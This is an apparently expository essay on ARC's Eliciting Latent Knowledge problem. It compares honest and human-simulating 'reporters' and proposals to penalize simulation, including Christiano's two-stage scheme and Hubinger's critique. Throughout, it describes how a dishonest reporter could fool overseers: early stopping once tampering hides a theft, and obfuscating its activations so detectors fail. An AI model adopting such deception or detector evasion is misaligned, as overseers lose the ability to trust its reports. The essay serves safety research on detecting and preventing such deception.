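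A robber might begin by altering the camera so that it always shows the diamond in place. Suppose this robber is highly competent, leaves no clue, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the predictor has inferred the tampering, it is clear that no human will believe the diamond is gone, even though the robber may not take it. The dishonest reporter stops at that point and says that the diamond is safe.

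This matters even if such robbers are rare. The SmartVault's own plan could include the tampering, and the search for highly rated plans would then favor it because it makes the reporter say that the diamond is safe. The Alignment Research Center later required every contest entry to handle the general situation, in which a model can predict the human's belief before it infers the truth.

### A timeline for three reporters

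We can compare the reporters with some made-up costs. Suppose the predictor works through a night at the vault in five steps.

| Step | What the predictor works out | Cost | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A robber enters the vault | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Something happens to the camera | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | The robber takes the diamond, or fails to | 30 | 50 |
| 4 | The rest of the night, including any clue | 40 | 90 |
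| 5 | The predicted footage | 10 | 100 |

The question is whether the diamond will be in the vault in the morning. The honest reporter uses 5 units of its own computation for translation. The simple simulator uses 2 for inference from the finished footage. The early-stopping simulator uses 5 for translation and 3 to check whether the human is already certain, for a total of 8.

The training data contain two kinds of night. On some, the fake screen goes up at step 2, the theft happens at step 3 and the screen rips at step 4. On others, an unnoticed fault freezes the camera's picture at step 2, and the robber then fails to open the display case. People who watch the frozen picture say the diamond is safe, and they happen to be right. The competent robber appears only after training.

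| Night | Honest reporter | Simple simulator | Early-stopping simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen rips (training) | "No" after step 3, cost 55 | "No" after step 5, cost 102 | "No" after step 3, cost 58 |
| Frozen camera (training) | "Yes" after step 3, cost 55 | "Yes" after step 5, cost 102 | "Yes" after step 2, cost 28 |
| Competent robber (later) | "No" after step 3, cost 55 | "Yes" after step 5, cost 102 | "Yes" after step 2, cost 28 |

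The penalty easily eliminates the simple simulator. The other two reporters also answer every training question correctly, so which one the penalty favors depends on the proportion q of training nights with a frozen camera. The early-stopping simulator's average penalty is 58 − 30q, which is below the honest reporter's 55 when q exceeds 10%.

The larger the predictor, the lower q has to be for the honest reporter to win. If the predictor took a thousand times as much computation to run and the check on the human's belief still took 3 units, stopping at step 2 would save 30,000 units, and the honest reporter would lose if even 0.01% of training nights had a frozen camera. Removing those nights from the data is difficult because the people labelling them don't know that the picture is frozen. A developer who learned of the problem in other ways could remove some of them, which would help in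 proportion to the number removed.

The example also shows that the counterexample needs a check that takes little computation but supports a strong conclusion, that nothing in the rest of the night will reveal the theft. With a careless robber, the check would usually find no argument for that conclusion. A reporter could learn the shortcut from frozen cameras and then use it only rarely, but it would be most likely to use it on plans that the SmartVault selects for their ratings.

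Christiano and colleagues would still use the penalty in practice. They name the version that supplies noise instead of latent variables as one of the few penalties at least worth trying.

### Limiting how much the reporter sees

Several entrants in ARC's 2022 contest kept the idea that the two reporters need different parts of the predictor, but replaced the penalty on computation with a limit on how much of the predictor the reporter can access. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* credits versions of this to Bryan Chen, Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Hilton, Kevin Wang, Maria Shakhova and Thane Ruthenis. One version penalizes the number of variables the reporter reads. Another trains a "reconstructor", a model that predicts the footage from the same activations the reporter sees, and penalizes the reporter when the reconstructor succeeds. A third changes the reporter's architecture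 so that it must do much of its computation with access to only a small part of the predictor. Whether any of these can work depends on who chooses the activations.

If the reporter can choose different activations for each input, the competent robber defeats the limit on how many it uses in almost the same way as the penalty on computation. The variables that describe the altered camera may be enough to work out what the human will believe, while working out the truth about the diamond requires those variables and many more. The reconstructor has a similar weakness. To predict the footage in detail, it might need to know how the light changes and when guards walk past, but the reporter needs neither to conclude that no human will suspect a theft. Some sets of activations can therefore reveal the human's belief while giving the reconstructor less information about the footage than any set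 that reveals the truth.

Fixing a small set of activations in advance for each question would prevent the reporter from choosing which ones to read. This might work for a predictor like the one in the Game of Life example, where most questions about a given place and time can be answered from the nearby cells. It fails if the predictor has no such local structure. The Alignment Research Center describes a predictor that keeps a list of claims in an internal language, where a claim's position depends on the order in which the predictor detected things. No fixed set of positions would reliably include the claim about the diamond, so an honest reporter would often lack the information it needs to answer. Letting the reporter search the list would bring back adaptive choice, and with it the problem of the competent robber.

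The remaining option is to give many reporters different random subsets and hope that some subsets permit translation and rule out simulation. A small calculation gives an idea of the odds. Suppose translation needs all of m particular activations, simulation needs all of k others, and each subset includes each activation with probability p. The proportion of useful subsets is

p^m × (1 − p^k)

With m = 100 and k = 3, the best choice of p makes about one subset in 90 useful, which is enough for a large collection of reporters. With m = 1,000,000 and k still 3, the best choice makes about one in 900,000 useful. When simulation needs far fewer activations than translation, nearly every subset that lets the translator work also lets the simulator work, which is the Alignment Research Center's counterexample. Dropping activations in correlated groups, such as everything close to the footage,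 could make useful subsets more common, but the Center expects the same counterexample to apply to cleverer patterns.

The early-belief problem also affects the proposal to reward reporters whose answers help a human predict the later footage, even though this proposal doesn't limit access. The human simulator scores well because it can use the predicted footage to describe a world in which a human would expect exactly that footage. This takes more computation, but a developer who tried to exploit that would again depend on the simulator not producing its answer until the footage has been predicted. There would also again be cases where the predictor identifies successful tampering before it determines what actually happened.

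### Keeping the translator and removing the shortcut

The early-stopping simulator contains a translator. On nights when the screen rips, it can answer at step 3 only because it can interpret the predictor's representation of the diamond. It answers dishonestly because it has an additional rule about when to stop. Christiano and colleagues regard this as progress because they think the hardest part of the problem is finding any question to which direct translation is the answer. The remaining task is to extract the translation.

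If developers knew the shortcut in advance, they could write the rule "answer yes once the human can no longer find out" by hand and search for a second component that achieves a low loss in combination with it. A human simulator would be a poor candidate, since it would have to wait for step 5 whenever the screen rips. The search should find a translator, and the developers could then delete the rule and use the translator alone. But they would not know which shortcuts to write down, because these depend on the predictor, on how humans reason and on the training data.

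Christiano and colleagues propose to learn the shortcuts as well, using a method called imitative generalization. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, which draws on work with Christiano at OpenAI, explains the method with a classifier for dog breeds. Every husky in the training photographs stands on snow, so a neural network may learn that white pixels in the lower half of the picture mean "husky". It will then fail on huskies standing on grass. Imitative generalization searches instead for notes N that people can use to label the photographs, and chooses the N that maximizes

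log P_H(N) + Σ log P_H(label | photograph, N)

The first term measures how plausible people find the notes before looking at the data. The second measures how well people who rely on the notes account for the training labels. A note about white pixels and a note about large, fluffy, wolf-like dogs fit the labels equally well, but people find the note about dogs more plausible. They then use the chosen notes to label photographs of huskies on grass, and a network learns to predict these labels, so people rather than the network generalize from snow to grass. Other networks imitate people's judgements of plausibility, because the search evaluates far too many notes for people to read.

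Instead of text, the notes could be a neural network with annotations, such as a statement that a certain neuron responds to dogs' ears. Someone could get good labels by annotating the snow detector as a husky detector, so people also have to judge whether the annotations fit the network's structure. They can reject the annotation if a supposed husky detector fires without any input from ears, tail or coat.

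To apply the method to the reporter, developers would ask a person with AI assistants to play the training game, answering questions about the vault with as little computation and as few errors as possible. The search would look for notes that help the person do well. On the nights in the timeline, good notes would explain where the predictor keeps track of the diamond and add that answering "yes" when the camera is permanently stuck saves time. After training, the developers would give the same person the same notes but ask them to say where the diamond really is. The person would then use the note about the predictor and ignore the one about saving time.

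The proposal assumes that the penalty is strong enough to make translation part of the best dishonest strategy. If a reporter that never translates can achieve a lower loss, the notes need not contain a translation. Christiano and colleagues consider the assumption less likely than not to hold. They are most hopeful about penalizing either computation time or dependence on downstream variables, combined with checks on consistency across inputs.

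Imitative generalization must also be at least as good as ordinary gradient descent at finding strategies for the training game. Christiano and colleagues think it might be considerably better if it is set up extremely well, because people bring useful prior knowledge to the search. But expressing a strategy in a form people can use may take more computation than building it directly into a network. *Imitative Generalisation* raises the same worry in more detail. There is no gradient to guide a search over text, some knowledge may be impossible to put into words at reasonable length, and nobody knows which annotations would let people use everything a network has learned. The essay calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

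Finally, the person has to recognize which notes are translations and which are shortcuts. A note could claim that a group of nodes represents the diamond's location when those nodes represent where people will think it is. Both descriptions fit the training nights, just as "snow" and "husky" both fit the photographs. People can catch the mislabelled husky detector because they know roughly what a husky detector should respond to. If the predictor's concepts are alien to them, they may have no such expectations about the diamond, so judging whether a note is plausible would help least where the translation is hardest to verify.

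## Penalizing use of the predictor's model of humans

So far, the human simulator has had to do the human's inference itself, starting from the predicted footage. But a predictor that forecasts people already contains a model of humans, and using that model is an easier way for the reporter to find out what a person would say.

### A simulator that needs only a pointer

Christiano described this risk in 2021, before the ELK report came out. His example is a system that watches several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. Suppose the system forecasts that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow. An honest reporter translates that forecast into words, while a human simulator looks up what the people who label the training data will write about Alice and repeats it. If the blackmailer deceives those people, the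 human simulator conceals the blackmail.

Both reporters use the same world model, so the comparison depends on what each has to add to it. The simulator adds a pointer to where the world model represents the labellers' answers, while the translator adds rules that connect the world model to every word it uses. Those rules are partly redundant, since the world model already describes people who speak the language, but the translator can't easily use that description.

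This kind of weight sharing undermines the original argument for penalizing complexity, which relied on the simulator having to contain an entire human model. It also weakens the time penalty, because if the predictor has already computed what a guard at the monitors will believe, the simulator can look that up with as little computation as the translator needs to look up the diamond. Christiano and colleagues consider some reuse of the human model almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and the reporter together.

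### What a direct penalty would have to measure

Let H be the variables that make up the predictor's model of humans. A direct penalty would set R(r) to how much reporter r's answers depend on H. The developer would have to find H and then measure this dependence.

Finding H is hard for much the same reason as finding the variables that represent the diamond. The activations in a trained network aren't labeled with descriptions like "what the guard believes", and a reliable method for identifying the right ones might also solve the original problem. The developer must also decide which variables count as part of the human model. If a guard who suspects a theft always sounds the alarm, a reporter can infer the guard's belief from the predicted sound without reading H. If H were extended to every consequence of human belief, it would include much of the footage and many variables that honest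 answers need.

Once the developer has identified H, they could measure the reporter's dependence on it by substitution. They would take a training night on which everyone sees the theft, replace the values in H with those from an uneventful night, and ask whether the diamond is still there. The translator would still answer "no", while the simulator would switch to "yes" and incur a penalty. The test fails for questions about people, such as whether the guard suspects a theft, because the honest answer should change too.

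Another option is to train a second network, an adversary, to extract facts about human reasoning from whatever the reporter reads, and to penalize the reporter when the adversary succeeds. But the adversary may learn those facts during its own training, and then its success reveals nothing about the reporter. Developers can't test for this by rerunning the process in worlds where humans think differently to see whether the adversary detects the difference. If they instead limit the adversary's training or computing power, the reporter may be able to use the facts in a form the adversary can't decode.

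Developers could also try to keep information about humans away from the predictor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a general case for research on safe AI without human models, but acknowledged that avoiding them seems difficult. Christiano thought that hiding the information perfectly would remove the simulator's shortcut, but he expected leaks. Human artifacts reveal much about human concepts, and the reporter could combine these pieces of information into something between translation and simulation. He was also uneasy about a safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system.

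### Learning language first and humans second

Christiano's own proposal, which does not require locating H, changes the order in which training accounts for the parts of the model, so that the translator's knowledge of language makes humans simpler to describe.

The model has a world model and two output heads. The honest head translates from the world model into language. The imitating head reports what a human would answer. Christiano describes learning as if it drew the model's parameters at random in two stages:

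1. Draw both heads and part of the world model, leaving out all the facts about how humans answer questions.
2. Draw the rest of the world model, including those facts. If the two heads disagree on any training question, discard this second draw and try again.

To see why the order matters, suppose a language has ten words, each with two possible meanings. The honest head needs ten bits to record the right meanings, and the human model needs another ten to record the meanings people use. The imitating head needs one bit, to point at the human model. Ordinary learning therefore takes 20 bits to specify the human model with the honest head, but only 11 with the imitating head. The two-stage scheme specifies both heads first, which takes 11 bits. Only one human model in 1,024 makes the heads agree, so requiring agreement specifies the human model with no further bits. The total is 11, the same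 as for the imitating head under ordinary learning, so the honest head is no longer at a disadvantage.

Christiano's own count uses a world model of N bits, where N is about a trillion, an honest head of 10,000 bits and an imitating head of 1,000. A component costs b bits if a random draw would produce it with probability 2^−b. A penalty on complexity alone compares

honest head: N + 10,000

imitating head: N + 1,000

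and selects the imitating head. In the two-stage scheme, the first stage costs N/2 + 11,000 bits, because it contains half the world model and both heads. The second would ordinarily cost another N/2. But discarding the draws on which the heads disagree makes each remaining draw more probable:

P(draw, given agreement) = P(draw) / P(agreement)

This saves log2(1 / P(agreement)) bits. If the training questions cover the language well, a randomly drawn human model will agree with the honest head only if it uses language correctly. Christiano assumes that this is as improbable as drawing a correct honest head, so its probability is 2^−10,000 and the saving is 10,000 bits. The total is

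(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

which equals the cost of imitation.

The count depends on that assumption. Christiano gives the deliberately silly example of a world model that simulates physics from the Big Bang until language users evolve. Humans drawn this way might use language correctly far more often than randomly drawn heads. If the probability of agreement were 2^−4,000, the scheme would save only 4,000 bits, and the total would be N + 7,000. Christiano thought he could handle such cases by combining the scheme with iterated amplification, in which people answer hard questions with help from many copies of an AI system.

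An ordinary complexity penalty alone could in principle lead to the same compressed description. But the model would then have to search for a matching human every time it ran, which would make it too slow to be useful. Christiano's scheme does this search during training instead.

### From random draws to gradient descent

Real training adjusts parameters gradually instead of drawing them at random. Christiano therefore measures complexity by the squared distance that the parameters move, which amounts to assuming a Gaussian prior around their starting values. Write θ0 for the starting parameters, θ1 for the parameters after the first stage and θ2 for the final ones. Training then maximizes

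fit(θ2) − |θ1 − θ0|² − |θ2 − θ1|² − k × gap(θ2) − log Z(θ1)

Here fit is the log probability that the answering head assigns to the labels, gap measures how often the heads disagree, and k is a large constant. Z(θ1) adds up the weight of every possible second stage:

Z(θ1) = ∫ exp(−|θ − θ1|² − k × gap(θ)) dθ

If few second stages make the heads agree, Z is small and −log Z is large, so this last term represents the bits saved.

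Computing Z exactly would require a compute-intensive search for each value of θ1. Christiano was fairly optimistic about avoiding this search, because the best second stage changes slowly as θ1 changes. Training could alternate between small updates to θ1 and to the second stage, much as training a generative adversarial network (GAN) alternates between updating a network that produces images and one trained to detect fakes.

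He was more worried about how the heads would come to agree. Training could reduce the gap by making the modelled world so simple that every question has a simple answer. To prevent this, he proposed a "stop gradient", which treats the honest head's answers as fixed while training reduces the gap. That made the algorithm look more likely to work but harder to analyze, and he wrote that he felt "very uneasy about the situation".

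### Why the best outcome is a tie

The agreement condition cannot save more bits than are needed to specify the honest head, because the second stage can always force agreement by replacing the imitating head with a copy of the honest one. This is true even if a random human model rarely agrees with the honest head. In Christiano's example, the replacement takes about 10,000 bits, so the probability of agreement cannot be much below 2^−10,000. The total therefore cannot fall much below N + 1,000, the number of bits needed for imitation.

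Forbidding changes to the heads would probably not raise this limit, because the second stage could still build a copy of the honest head into the world model, for example by filling that model with people who answer questions exactly as the honest head does. So the scheme can remove the bias towards imitation but can't create one towards honesty.

Christiano proposed to break the tie with two labelling processes. The simple process asks a person in the scene. The complex process gathers camera footage, answers from many people and computer records, then makes the best possible judgement with help from AI systems. It can also label hypothetical situations from a generative model.

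These processes yield two datasets. The small one contains cases where the simple process is right, and is used to check whether the heads agree. The large one adds perhaps a tenth as many cases where the simple process is wrong and the complex process catches the mistake. The answering head has to fit the large dataset, which could include correctly labeled cases of blackmail that the person in the scene doesn't know about.

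A head can now be honest (10,000 bits), imitate the simple process (1,000) or imitate the complex process (2,000). A head that imitates the simple process cannot be the answering head, because it gets the added cases wrong. That leaves six combinations.

| Answering head | Other head | Cost of heads | Saving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Imitates simple | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
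| Honest | Imitates complex | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Honest | Honest | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Imitates complex | Imitates simple | At least 2,000 | Under 1,000 | Over N + 1,000 |
| Imitates complex | Imitates complex | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
| Imitates complex | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |

Identical heads need only one description, but they always agree, so the condition saves no bits. The combination that needs the fewest bits has an honest answering head, but the next best needs at most 1,000 more.

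Christiano calls the assumptions behind this result "somewhat-heroic". The honest head must agree with every label in both datasets, and imitating the complex process must be harder than imitating the simple one. He thinks the second assumption is most plausible if the complex process uses AI assistants as large as the model, which would make them hard for it to simulate. He worries that imitating the simple process efficiently may require equally complicated tricks.

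The small dataset must also be rich enough to offset the bits the honest head adds. In the table, a saving of 8,900 bits instead of 10,000 would raise the first row's total to N + 2,100, which is more than the total for a model in which both heads imitate the complex process. Finally, agreement between the two imitating heads must be unsurprising enough to save fewer than 1,000 bits. Christiano thinks it might be, since the two processes give the same answer in ordinary cases.

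### Free conditions that a dishonest model can use

Evan Hubinger worked on the proposal with Christiano. His *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) restates it formally and looks for ways it could fail. In his version, a world model supplies axioms, a deduction procedure derives statements from them, and a head turns these statements into an answer. The honest head converts the question into a logical statement and looks up whether that statement holds. The imitating head treats the question only as a string of characters and searches for a statement about what a human would answer.

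Hubinger thinks it quite plausible that a plain preference for simplicity would not favor imitation, because a world model containing humans must hold a lot of information about language that the honest head could reuse. But if the world model represents people as neurons, their language may be too hard to extract. If it represents human language and reasoning at a higher level, it may include human mistakes, and an honest head that reuses this representation would copy them too.

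The two-stage scheme has several weaknesses. One is that the saving requires facts about humans to go into the second stage and almost everything else into the first, and specifying that division may itself take bits. Christiano's squared distances make this worse, because they favor spreading every change evenly between the stages. Moving a parameter by 2 in one stage adds 4 to the penalty, while moving it by 1 in each stage adds 2. Hubinger suggests networks that can grow during training, with a penalty proportional to their size, so that splitting a component between the stages would not lower the penalty.

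A more serious weakness is that the agreement test gives any model a free condition. Instead of using it to compare two heads, a dishonest model could put its whole world model into the second stage and keep only the draws that are logically consistent, which might save many bits. An honest model could impose the same condition and also test for agreement, but the two savings may overlap. Suppose consistency saves 50,000 bits and already determines part of how people use language, so that agreement saves only another 7,000. The honest model then needs N + 11,000 − 57,000 bits, or N − 46,000. The dishonest one needs N + 1,000 − 50,000, or N − 49,000, so the regularizer favors it. Hubinger calls this the composition problem. He tentatively proposes imposing conditions in several rounds, so that consistency can also shorten the description of the honest head.

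The original scheme is especially vulnerable because it tests for agreement on the training data. A dishonest model can replace that test with a requirement that the first half of each training input predict the second half. This gives the model information about the data without penalty. That information may be enough to determine most of how humans speak, in which case testing for agreement would save almost nothing. Hubinger thinks this is probably the original version's most damaging flaw.

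He therefore tries testing agreement on all possible inputs instead. To predict only real data, a dishonest model must now describe which inputs are real, which might take as many bits as the world model. A model could avoid this with cryptographic signatures, by requiring good predictions only for documents signed with a key that appears in the data. If the network searching for violations can copy signed documents from the data but cannot sign new ones, the condition applies only to real documents. Denying that network access to the data would prevent this, but might make the method impossible to implement.

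Testing on all inputs also includes questions that no human could answer correctly, and an honest head should give different answers from people on these. The test must skip those questions, so it needs a rule for what a human should understand. A rule based on what the human does understand would be circular, because the heads would then pass automatically. Hubinger has no satisfactory rule, although he suspects a simple one exists.

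The rule creates a problem that he considers basically fatal to this version. The second stage could fill in a human who understands nothing. The rule would then exempt every question, and the model would pass the test without agreeing about anything. Such a human doesn't fit the training data, but the possibility still ruins the saving, which depends on how rarely a random draw passes. If a random draw produced such a human with probability 2^−500, the test could save at most about 500 bits, and the honest model would need at least N + 10,500 bits. Hubinger suggests limiting the test to basic facts about the world, if someone can define "basic" simply and without using the human model.

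Another attack is to choose a human model that makes the world easier to describe. Predicting what people would do if they lived for a million years may take many bits, so the model could describe people who would never choose to live that long. The training data would not reveal the difference. Christiano's stop gradient should remove some of this incentive. Hubinger translates the stop gradient into a procedure of random draws that favors the intended human model by a factor of two, which may not be enough in severe cases. The procedure also draws uniformly from all possible models, which is probably impossible with neural networks.

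Requiring agreement is also a problem for open questions. One reader pointed out that "How should I design a chair?" has many honest answers, and a head that reliably picks the one a human would choose has to predict the human. Christiano replied that training should penalize only answers that are clearly worse than an alternative, and that people could debate what is relevant, with the honest head supplying the facts. He added that there were more important problems, which were very likely to make the whole family of approaches fail.

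### When the two world models differ

One of those problems is ontology mismatch, which requires the honest head to contain the translation f, while the original human simulator can do without it. The simulator needs the human's world model to interpret the predicted footage, but Christiano's two-stage scheme may supply that model with little added complexity.

Suppose the first stage contains the predictor's world model without its humans. The honest version adds f and then fills in humans who agree with the translated answers. The dishonest version fills in the humans together with their world model, on condition that the simulator agrees with them and both world models fit the same observations. The comparison therefore depends on how well each version predicts the human's world model.

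Christiano expects the dishonest version to guess better. People may have acquired their world model through something like a search for simple explanations that predict well, so a preference for simplicity is almost ideal for guessing that model. There is no similar reason to expect a randomly chosen translation of the predictor's variables to produce human concepts.

As a made-up example, suppose f takes 50,000 bits to specify, while the human's world model takes 8,000 once it has to fit the same observations as the predictor's. A randomly drawn human would then have the right concepts with a probability of about 2^−8,000, so agreement with the honest head would offset about 8,000 of f's bits and leave 42,000. The simulator also has to include the human's world model, but agreement can offset all the bits that adds. Balancing the complexity of the two heads no longer works, because f can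 be far more complex than what it helps to predict.

This argument is abstract, and Christiano called it shaky. He had not worked through concrete world models, and f might turn out to be simple. He also considered requiring translation to be continuous, so that similar states of the predictor map to similar human states, as they do for a translator. A simulator violates this requirement because it maps a perfectly faked camera picture to "the diamond is safe" and a slightly flawed fake to "someone has tampered with the camera", although the two situations are almost the same. But he found no way to define the right notion of similarity inside the predictor without using the simulator's own mapping.

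### A reporter that learns about humans unaided

The simulator described in the mismatch argument needs only the footage from the predictor, so a penalty on using H would not affect it. Christiano had already observed that the question-answering data alone contain enough information to infer how humans see the world. A reporter could build its own human model from those data, even if developers had hidden all other information about people.

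Christiano and colleagues therefore stopped treating weight sharing as the main difficulty. They argue that preventing a reporter from reusing the predictor's model of humans would not stop it from simulating humans unaided, which can still be simpler than translating honestly. They expect any method that does prevent unaided simulation to rely on something other than simplicity, and they think the two kinds of simulator are otherwise similar. The unaided simulator is also a cleaner counterexample because it applies whether or not the predictor models people. They call this change of focus a small step forward, and they doubt that the predictor's model of humans could be used to help the translator.

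We can see when a reuse penalty matters by comparing three costs. Let p be the cost of a simulator that points to the predictor's human model, u the cost of one that builds its own, and t the cost of the translator. If all three fit the training data, a penalty of strength λ selects the reporter with the smallest of

p + λR, u and t

where R is the pointing simulator's dependence on H. A large enough λ eliminates the pointing simulator, but the translator still has to beat the unaided one. The penalty therefore changes the outcome in favor of honesty only if

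p < t < u

With Christiano's figures of 1,000 bits for p and 10,000 for t, the penalty succeeds if modeling humans without the predictor's help takes a million bits. If the predictor were stranger and t rose to ten million bits, the penalty would only replace a simulator that uses the predictor's model of humans with one that builds its own.

### The case for a penalty when unaided simulation is expensive

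The argument that blocking reuse is not enough depends on u being smaller than t. It is a good worst-case argument because nobody has found a limit on the complexity of translation, but it does not show that u is smaller for any particular predictor. If the predictor's concepts are close to human ones, translation may well be simpler than unaided simulation, especially for a reporter that answers only questions about diamonds.

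In such cases, simulation might be simpler than translation only because of weight sharing. A reuse penalty would then restore the original argument for preferring simple reporters. It could also support a penalty on computation time, by forcing the simulator to do inference that it would otherwise look up. This would help only if the training questions made that inference hard. It also would not affect the early-stopping simulator's shortcut unless recognizing that a human is already certain required the predictor's human model.

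A reporter trained on a few thousand answers may not have enough information to learn a detailed human model, but it could still learn a pointer to the predictor's. Christiano and colleagues would like reporters to learn from fewer examples, because this makes occasional labelling errors less harmful, but they recognize that letting a reporter learn faster by sharing the predictor's parameters may favor imitation. A reuse penalty could make such sharing safer. However, they expect the hardest cases to require a lot of data anyway, because the honest reporter is itself complex in those cases, and with more data a reporter is better able to learn a human model without using the predictor's.

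These advantages depend on a reasonably accurate measure of reuse. If H includes variables that describe the vault as well as the people in it, the penalty also applies to the translator, and training could favor unaided simulation. If H leaves out part of the human model, the simulator can use that part without penalty, and if the simulator is obfuscated, there might be no distinct human model to find. A developer who trains many reporters, and rejects a plan if any of them reports tampering, could include some trained with a reuse penalty without relying on it. A badly chosen H would then waste those reporters but not affect the others.

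## Cases with no separate human model to penalize

Every penalty on human modelling has a hidden premise: some identifiable part of the predictor or the reporter is the human model, and developers can find that part and remove it, replace it or compare it with something else. The substitution test depends on this premise. A developer swaps H, the variables for people, between two nights and checks whether the reporter's answer about the diamond changes. If the predictor's state splits neatly into h, which covers people's beliefs and reasoning, and w, which covers everything else, the developer compares

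r(w, h) with r(w, h′)

where h′ comes from the other night. The translator's answer depends only on w, so it doesn't change.

The predictor's training doesn't require it to keep w and h separate. If its state is a reversible scrambling of the two, it has the same information and can forecast equally well, but no single number in the state belongs to h alone. The developer would have to undo the scrambling before running the test. That may be easy if the scrambling mixes only a few numbers, but it may not be that simple.

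### Looking for the human model in the reporter

Several entrants in ARC's 2022 contest proposed examining the reporter instead. A human simulator does inference in the human's model, so it should contain a description of that model and do much of the same computation as a person. The Alignment Research Center lists three ways to recognize this:

- Train an auxiliary model to predict human behavior from the reporter's activations, and penalize the reporter if it succeeds.
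- Measure how far the reporter has to be from its present form before it predicts human behavior well, and penalize short distances.
- Look for structural similarities between the reporter and a model that is known to predict humans accurately.

Each of these needs a task that involves predicting humans but differs from answering questions well. The training questions don't provide such a task, because the human answers them correctly. The Center suggests using people's estimates of their own uncertainty, or questions that people are unsure about, which the training data leave out.

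Suppose a shadow crosses the pedestal on a dim night, and a viewer thinks there is a 60% chance the diamond is still there. The predictor has inferred that a moth flew past the lens. A human simulator has to compute something close to the viewer's 60%. An auxiliary model might find that number in the simulator's activations, but not in those of a translator that reads only the diamond's position.

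The auxiliary model's success is informative only if it couldn't have done as well alone. We could therefore define the penalty as the reduction in its error when it gains access to the reporter:

R(r) = error without r − error with r

If the auxiliary model's estimates of viewers' confidence are off by 20 percentage points without the reporter and by 5 with it, the penalty is 15. But if the auxiliary model has learned enough about people to get within 5 points without the reporter, the simulator's penalty is zero. The discussion of *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* raises the same problem for adversaries in general.

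Calvin McCarter entered a "mind-blindness" strategy that compares what two networks compute on the same input. The developer first trains a human simulator on purpose. It receives the predictor's state and a question about what a person believes, and learns to predict how the person would explain their answer. A second network, the detector, tries to predict this simulator's activations from the reporter's. The reporter learns to answer correctly while making the detector fail, so its loss is

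L(r) = A(r) − λ × D(r)

where D(r) is the error of a detector trained against r.

McCarter argued that a dishonest reporter could easily produce deliberately bad predictions of people, and its weights might even look innocent, but that it would be harder for it to run a simulation on real inputs without leaving traces in its activations. His strategy also doesn't require developers to locate H, since they have their own simulator for comparison. He had not fully analyzed whether the strategy works against ARC's known counterexamples.

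### An obfuscated simulator

The Alignment Research Center gave this family of proposals honorable mentions rather than prizes because a deliberately obfuscated simulator defeats all of them. Any reporter has a more complicated version that gives the same answers but is hard to adapt to other tasks.

Suppose a simulator stores its conclusions about a viewer in 20 bits. An obfuscated version computes a 20-bit mask by applying a complicated function to the noise in the camera's picture, then flips each stored bit where the mask has a 1. A detector that cannot compute the mask guesses each conclusion correctly half the time. When someone asks about the diamond, the reporter unmasks only the bit it needs to answer.

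A detector could in principle learn the masking function. The Center replies that undoing an obfuscation can be much more complex than learning to predict humans from scratch, so access to the reporter would not help. Its extreme example is indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for rewriting a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs of the same size it came from. Many researchers consider this possible, and it would leave a developer essentially unable to do anything with the reporter except run it. The Center believes that simpler obfuscation would defeat each of the concrete proposals.

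We can work out how much a detection penalty still achieves. Let u be the cost of an unaided simulator, o the additional cost of obfuscating it, and t the cost of the translator. If detection is perfect except against obfuscation, and never penalizes the translator, the penalty changes the outcome in favor of honesty only if

u < t < u + o

If u is 100,000 bits and o is 20,000, the penalty makes training favor a translator that takes 110,000 bits, but not one that takes 500,000. Increasing λ doesn't help, because the obfuscated simulator avoids the penalty entirely. As the predictor grows, t might grow too, but o doesn't have to.

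The counterexample therefore assumes that simulation is much simpler and faster than translation. If the two are close, obfuscation could make the simulator more complex or slower than the translator, especially if obfuscation takes a lot of computation and the developer also penalizes time. It's also unclear whether training would find an obfuscated simulator, because the Center compares finished reporters and does not trace how gradient descent might reach them. But training against a detector favors any small change that makes the reporter harder to read, so obfuscation could develop gradually.

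### People as particles

An obfuscated simulator still contains a human model, but other predictors represent people without any part that we could call a model of their beliefs.

Suppose the predictor works in terms of low-level physics, with one node per cubic millimeter, and a guard is sitting at the monitors. The guard's head takes up roughly four million nodes, and no single node represents the guard's belief that the diamond is safe. The belief depends on the state of a great many nodes, and finding the right function of them is probably harder than finding one that identifies a diamond.

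The developer could treat the whole head as H and penalize the reporter for using any of it. But the people who label the data may be in another building and watch the footage a week later, so the predictor's state may not include their heads. A reporter that simulates them from the footage, using its own knowledge of how people reason, would then incur no penalty.

In this case, the predictor represents both people and the diamond only as patterns of particles. A simulator that points to the predictor's human model would have to decode brains, so training is unlikely to produce it even without a reuse penalty. That leaves the unaided simulator and the translator, and translation is also hardest here because the translator has to identify the diamond from particles.

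Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that forecasts social events without referring to anyone's beliefs. It might forecast that the guard will report "all clear" without representing what the guard thinks. A reporter could then take the simulator's shortcut by copying the forecast report, which requires only a short pointer, but a developer who searched the predictor for beliefs would find nothing to penalize.

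To block this shortcut, the penalty would have to cover forecasts of human speech as well as beliefs. It would then also penalize honest answers about what the guard will report. The developer could exempt such questions, but the translator may need the predicted words to answer other questions too. For example, if the predictor represents a power failure only through the complaints people will make about it, the translator has to use those complaints to answer questions about the power.

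### Facts with no fixed place

A predictor might represent beliefs explicitly but store them in unpredictable places. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, the predictor keeps a list of claims in an internal language. Limits on what the reporter may read fail for this predictor, and rewarding reuse of the predictor's latent variables has trouble with it too. On two nights, the list might begin with the following claims.

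| Position | First night | Second night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A robber enters | The guard arrives late |
| 2 | The guard thinks the diamond is safe | The diamond is on the pedestal |
| 3 | The diamond is in the robber's bag | The guard thinks the diamond is safe |

A developer who studied the first night might conclude that position 2 belongs to H. Copying that position from the second night into the first would remove the guard's belief and add a false claim about the diamond, so the state would represent it as both on the pedestal and in the bag. An honest reporter might then change its answer and be penalized for relying on a human model it never used.

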